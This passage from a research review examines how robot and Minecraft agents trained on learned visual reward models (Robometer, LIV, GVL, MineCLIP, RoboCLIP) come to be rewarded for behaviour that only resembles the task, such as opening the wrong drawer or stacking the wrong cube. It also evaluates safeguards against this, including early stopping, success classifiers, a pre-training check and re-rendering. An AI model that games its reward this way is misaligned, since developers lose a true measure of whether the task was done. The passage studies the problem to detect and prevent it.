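In four of the drawer runs, LIV's similarity score rose by about 0.022, three times as much as in the stacking runs, but none of the four showed a clear gain in success. These agents also raised their reward without learning the task, though not by opening the wrong drawer more often. The drawer runs are therefore not evidence that LIV's score was safe.

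### Attempts that people rejected

The wrong drawer is one example of behaviour that resembles success. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, looked for others in videos of real robots. They tested the reward models ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, which prompts a generative model (here GPT-5) to estimate progress. Human evaluators had scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues measured how often each reward model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluator.

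The models matched human judgments on 72 to 77 percent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52 to 62 percent for using tools, where guessing would give 50 percent. In a separate video, two robot hands had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising. In another, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate while pouring, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND still rose.

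Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically reward behaviour that people would reject, such as unsafe contact and shortcuts that only look like the task. The rankings alone do not establish this, because a model can also rank attempts wrongly by scoring the better one too low. Each attempt's score was the sum of its scores at every step, so its length could also have affected its rank. No agent was trained on these rewards, so the videos show misspecification but only suggest what an agent might learn to exploit.

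### What carries over to contrastive rewards

The selection effect applies to any reward that overrates some of the behaviours available to the agent, regardless of how the model computes its score. The stacking experiment shows the effect with a contrastive model.

Minecraft agents probably also receive rewards for behaviour that only resembles the task, though the details may differ. MineCLIP can distinguish a cow from a sheep by appearance, whereas two drawers in the same cabinet differ mainly in position. An agent trained with MineCLIP may therefore be more likely to approach the right animal without hunting it than to hunt the wrong one. CLIP4MC could make approaching without hunting more common, because Jiang and colleagues trained it to treat the target's apparent size as a proxy for progress.

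Progress models' tendency to follow elapsed time is less likely to carry over to MineCLIP and CLIP. MineCLIP takes only 16 frames as input and CLIP only one, so neither can track how long an episode has lasted.

RoboCLIP's reward is the dot product of two embeddings, so unlike MineCLIP's, it grows with their length as well as their similarity. Gumbsch and colleagues found that RoboCLIP's scores for successful videos of the same task could differ by a factor of up to 1,000, and agents trained with its rescaled scores solved none of the four Meta-World tasks tested. Using cosine similarity instead removes the effect of length.

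Better prompts may help contrastive models less. Demo2Reward's prompts are checklists with conditions, exceptions and things to ignore, while CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens and handles negation poorly. Demo2Reward's search could still choose a short goal description and a set of negative prompts, because it needs only labelled clips and error rates.

Negative prompts might not have prevented the wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues tried a similar correction with Robometer, subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction. Successes then outscored wrong-drawer failures only 19 percent of the time, less often than without the correction.

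### Safeguards during training

**Stopping early.** Luo and colleagues tested their policies at several points during training with Robometer. The table gives the percentage-point changes in the second drawer study.

| Training rounds | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Stopping earlier would have reduced both wrong-drawer failures and successes. Early stopping is more useful once success has started to fall, as in the lower rows of the numerical example. But the learned reward is still rising at that point, so developers need some other measure to know when to stop.

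Automatically stopping individual episodes has a similar problem. Robometer's published training method ends an episode when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In the experiments with 24 noise patterns, the prediction exceeded this threshold in 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures and 73 percent of successes. Training with this method still increased wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points.

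Luo and colleagues added a second evaluator, a small classifier that predicts success, and multiplied Robometer's score by its output. They trained the classifier on 384 attempts labeled by the simulator. Three quarters of the attempts came from earlier policies, including some trained on a learned reward, so the classifier could learn from episodes in which a policy exploited the reward. In the second drawer study, the combined reward raised success by 15.5 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer alone, and wrong-drawer failures did not increase.

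The classifier alone did equally well, with a gain of 15.8 points. In the stacking experiment, agents reached 88 percent success with a similar classifier whether or not the reward also included LIV's score, so the classifier had in effect replaced the original evaluator. The classifiers required hundreds of labelled attempts for the drawer and more than 2,500 for stacking. The results do not show how much the exploited episodes contributed.

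Adding an unreliable second check to a reward can increase reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained generative models with rule-based rewards to answer or refuse questions about images. They then added a rule that checked for keywords describing the image. For their smallest model, the share of answers that a much larger model classified as reward hacking rose from 25.5 to 27.7 percent. On questions about charts, using a generative model to check the visual evidence reduced reward hacking.

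Tian and colleagues added examples of failed attempts to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Adding videos of them improved ranking accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of a failure improved it by about 10 percent on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit for new tasks could be smaller. The method also requires a model that accepts examples in its prompt, and CLIP and MineCLIP do not.

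Luo and colleagues propose a check to run before training. The initial policy makes between 120 and 512 attempts, and a person or the simulator sorts them into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. If the wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. This prediction was correct in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made it before training in seven of them.

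The check also predicted the effect of moving the objects. In one stacking arrangement with a near-red second cube, Robometer scored wrong stacks 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, and training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent. When the two cubes were swapped, the check predicted no increase, and training eliminated the wrong stacks.

This method can find only failures that the initial policy already produces and that people think to label separately. Catching new exploits requires checks during training, and the selection effect suggests starting with the highest-scoring attempts. The top 16 attempts in Luo and colleagues' collection include 13 wrong-drawer failures, while a random 16 would include about three. Yao and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring failures among the answers whose reward has risen since training began.

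When training in a simulator, Luo and colleagues can remove the reward for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, they return every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, render the images again and score them with Robometer. With this reward, stacking success rose from 19 to 82 percent, with no wrong stacks. On the drawer task, the results matched those of training on true completion.

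A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, failed because opening the middle drawer usually nudges the others. Re-rendering needs no human labels, but it corrects only rewards for moving the wrong object. It would not stop a Minecraft agent from staring at a cow it was supposed to hunt, since the cow is the object named in the instruction.
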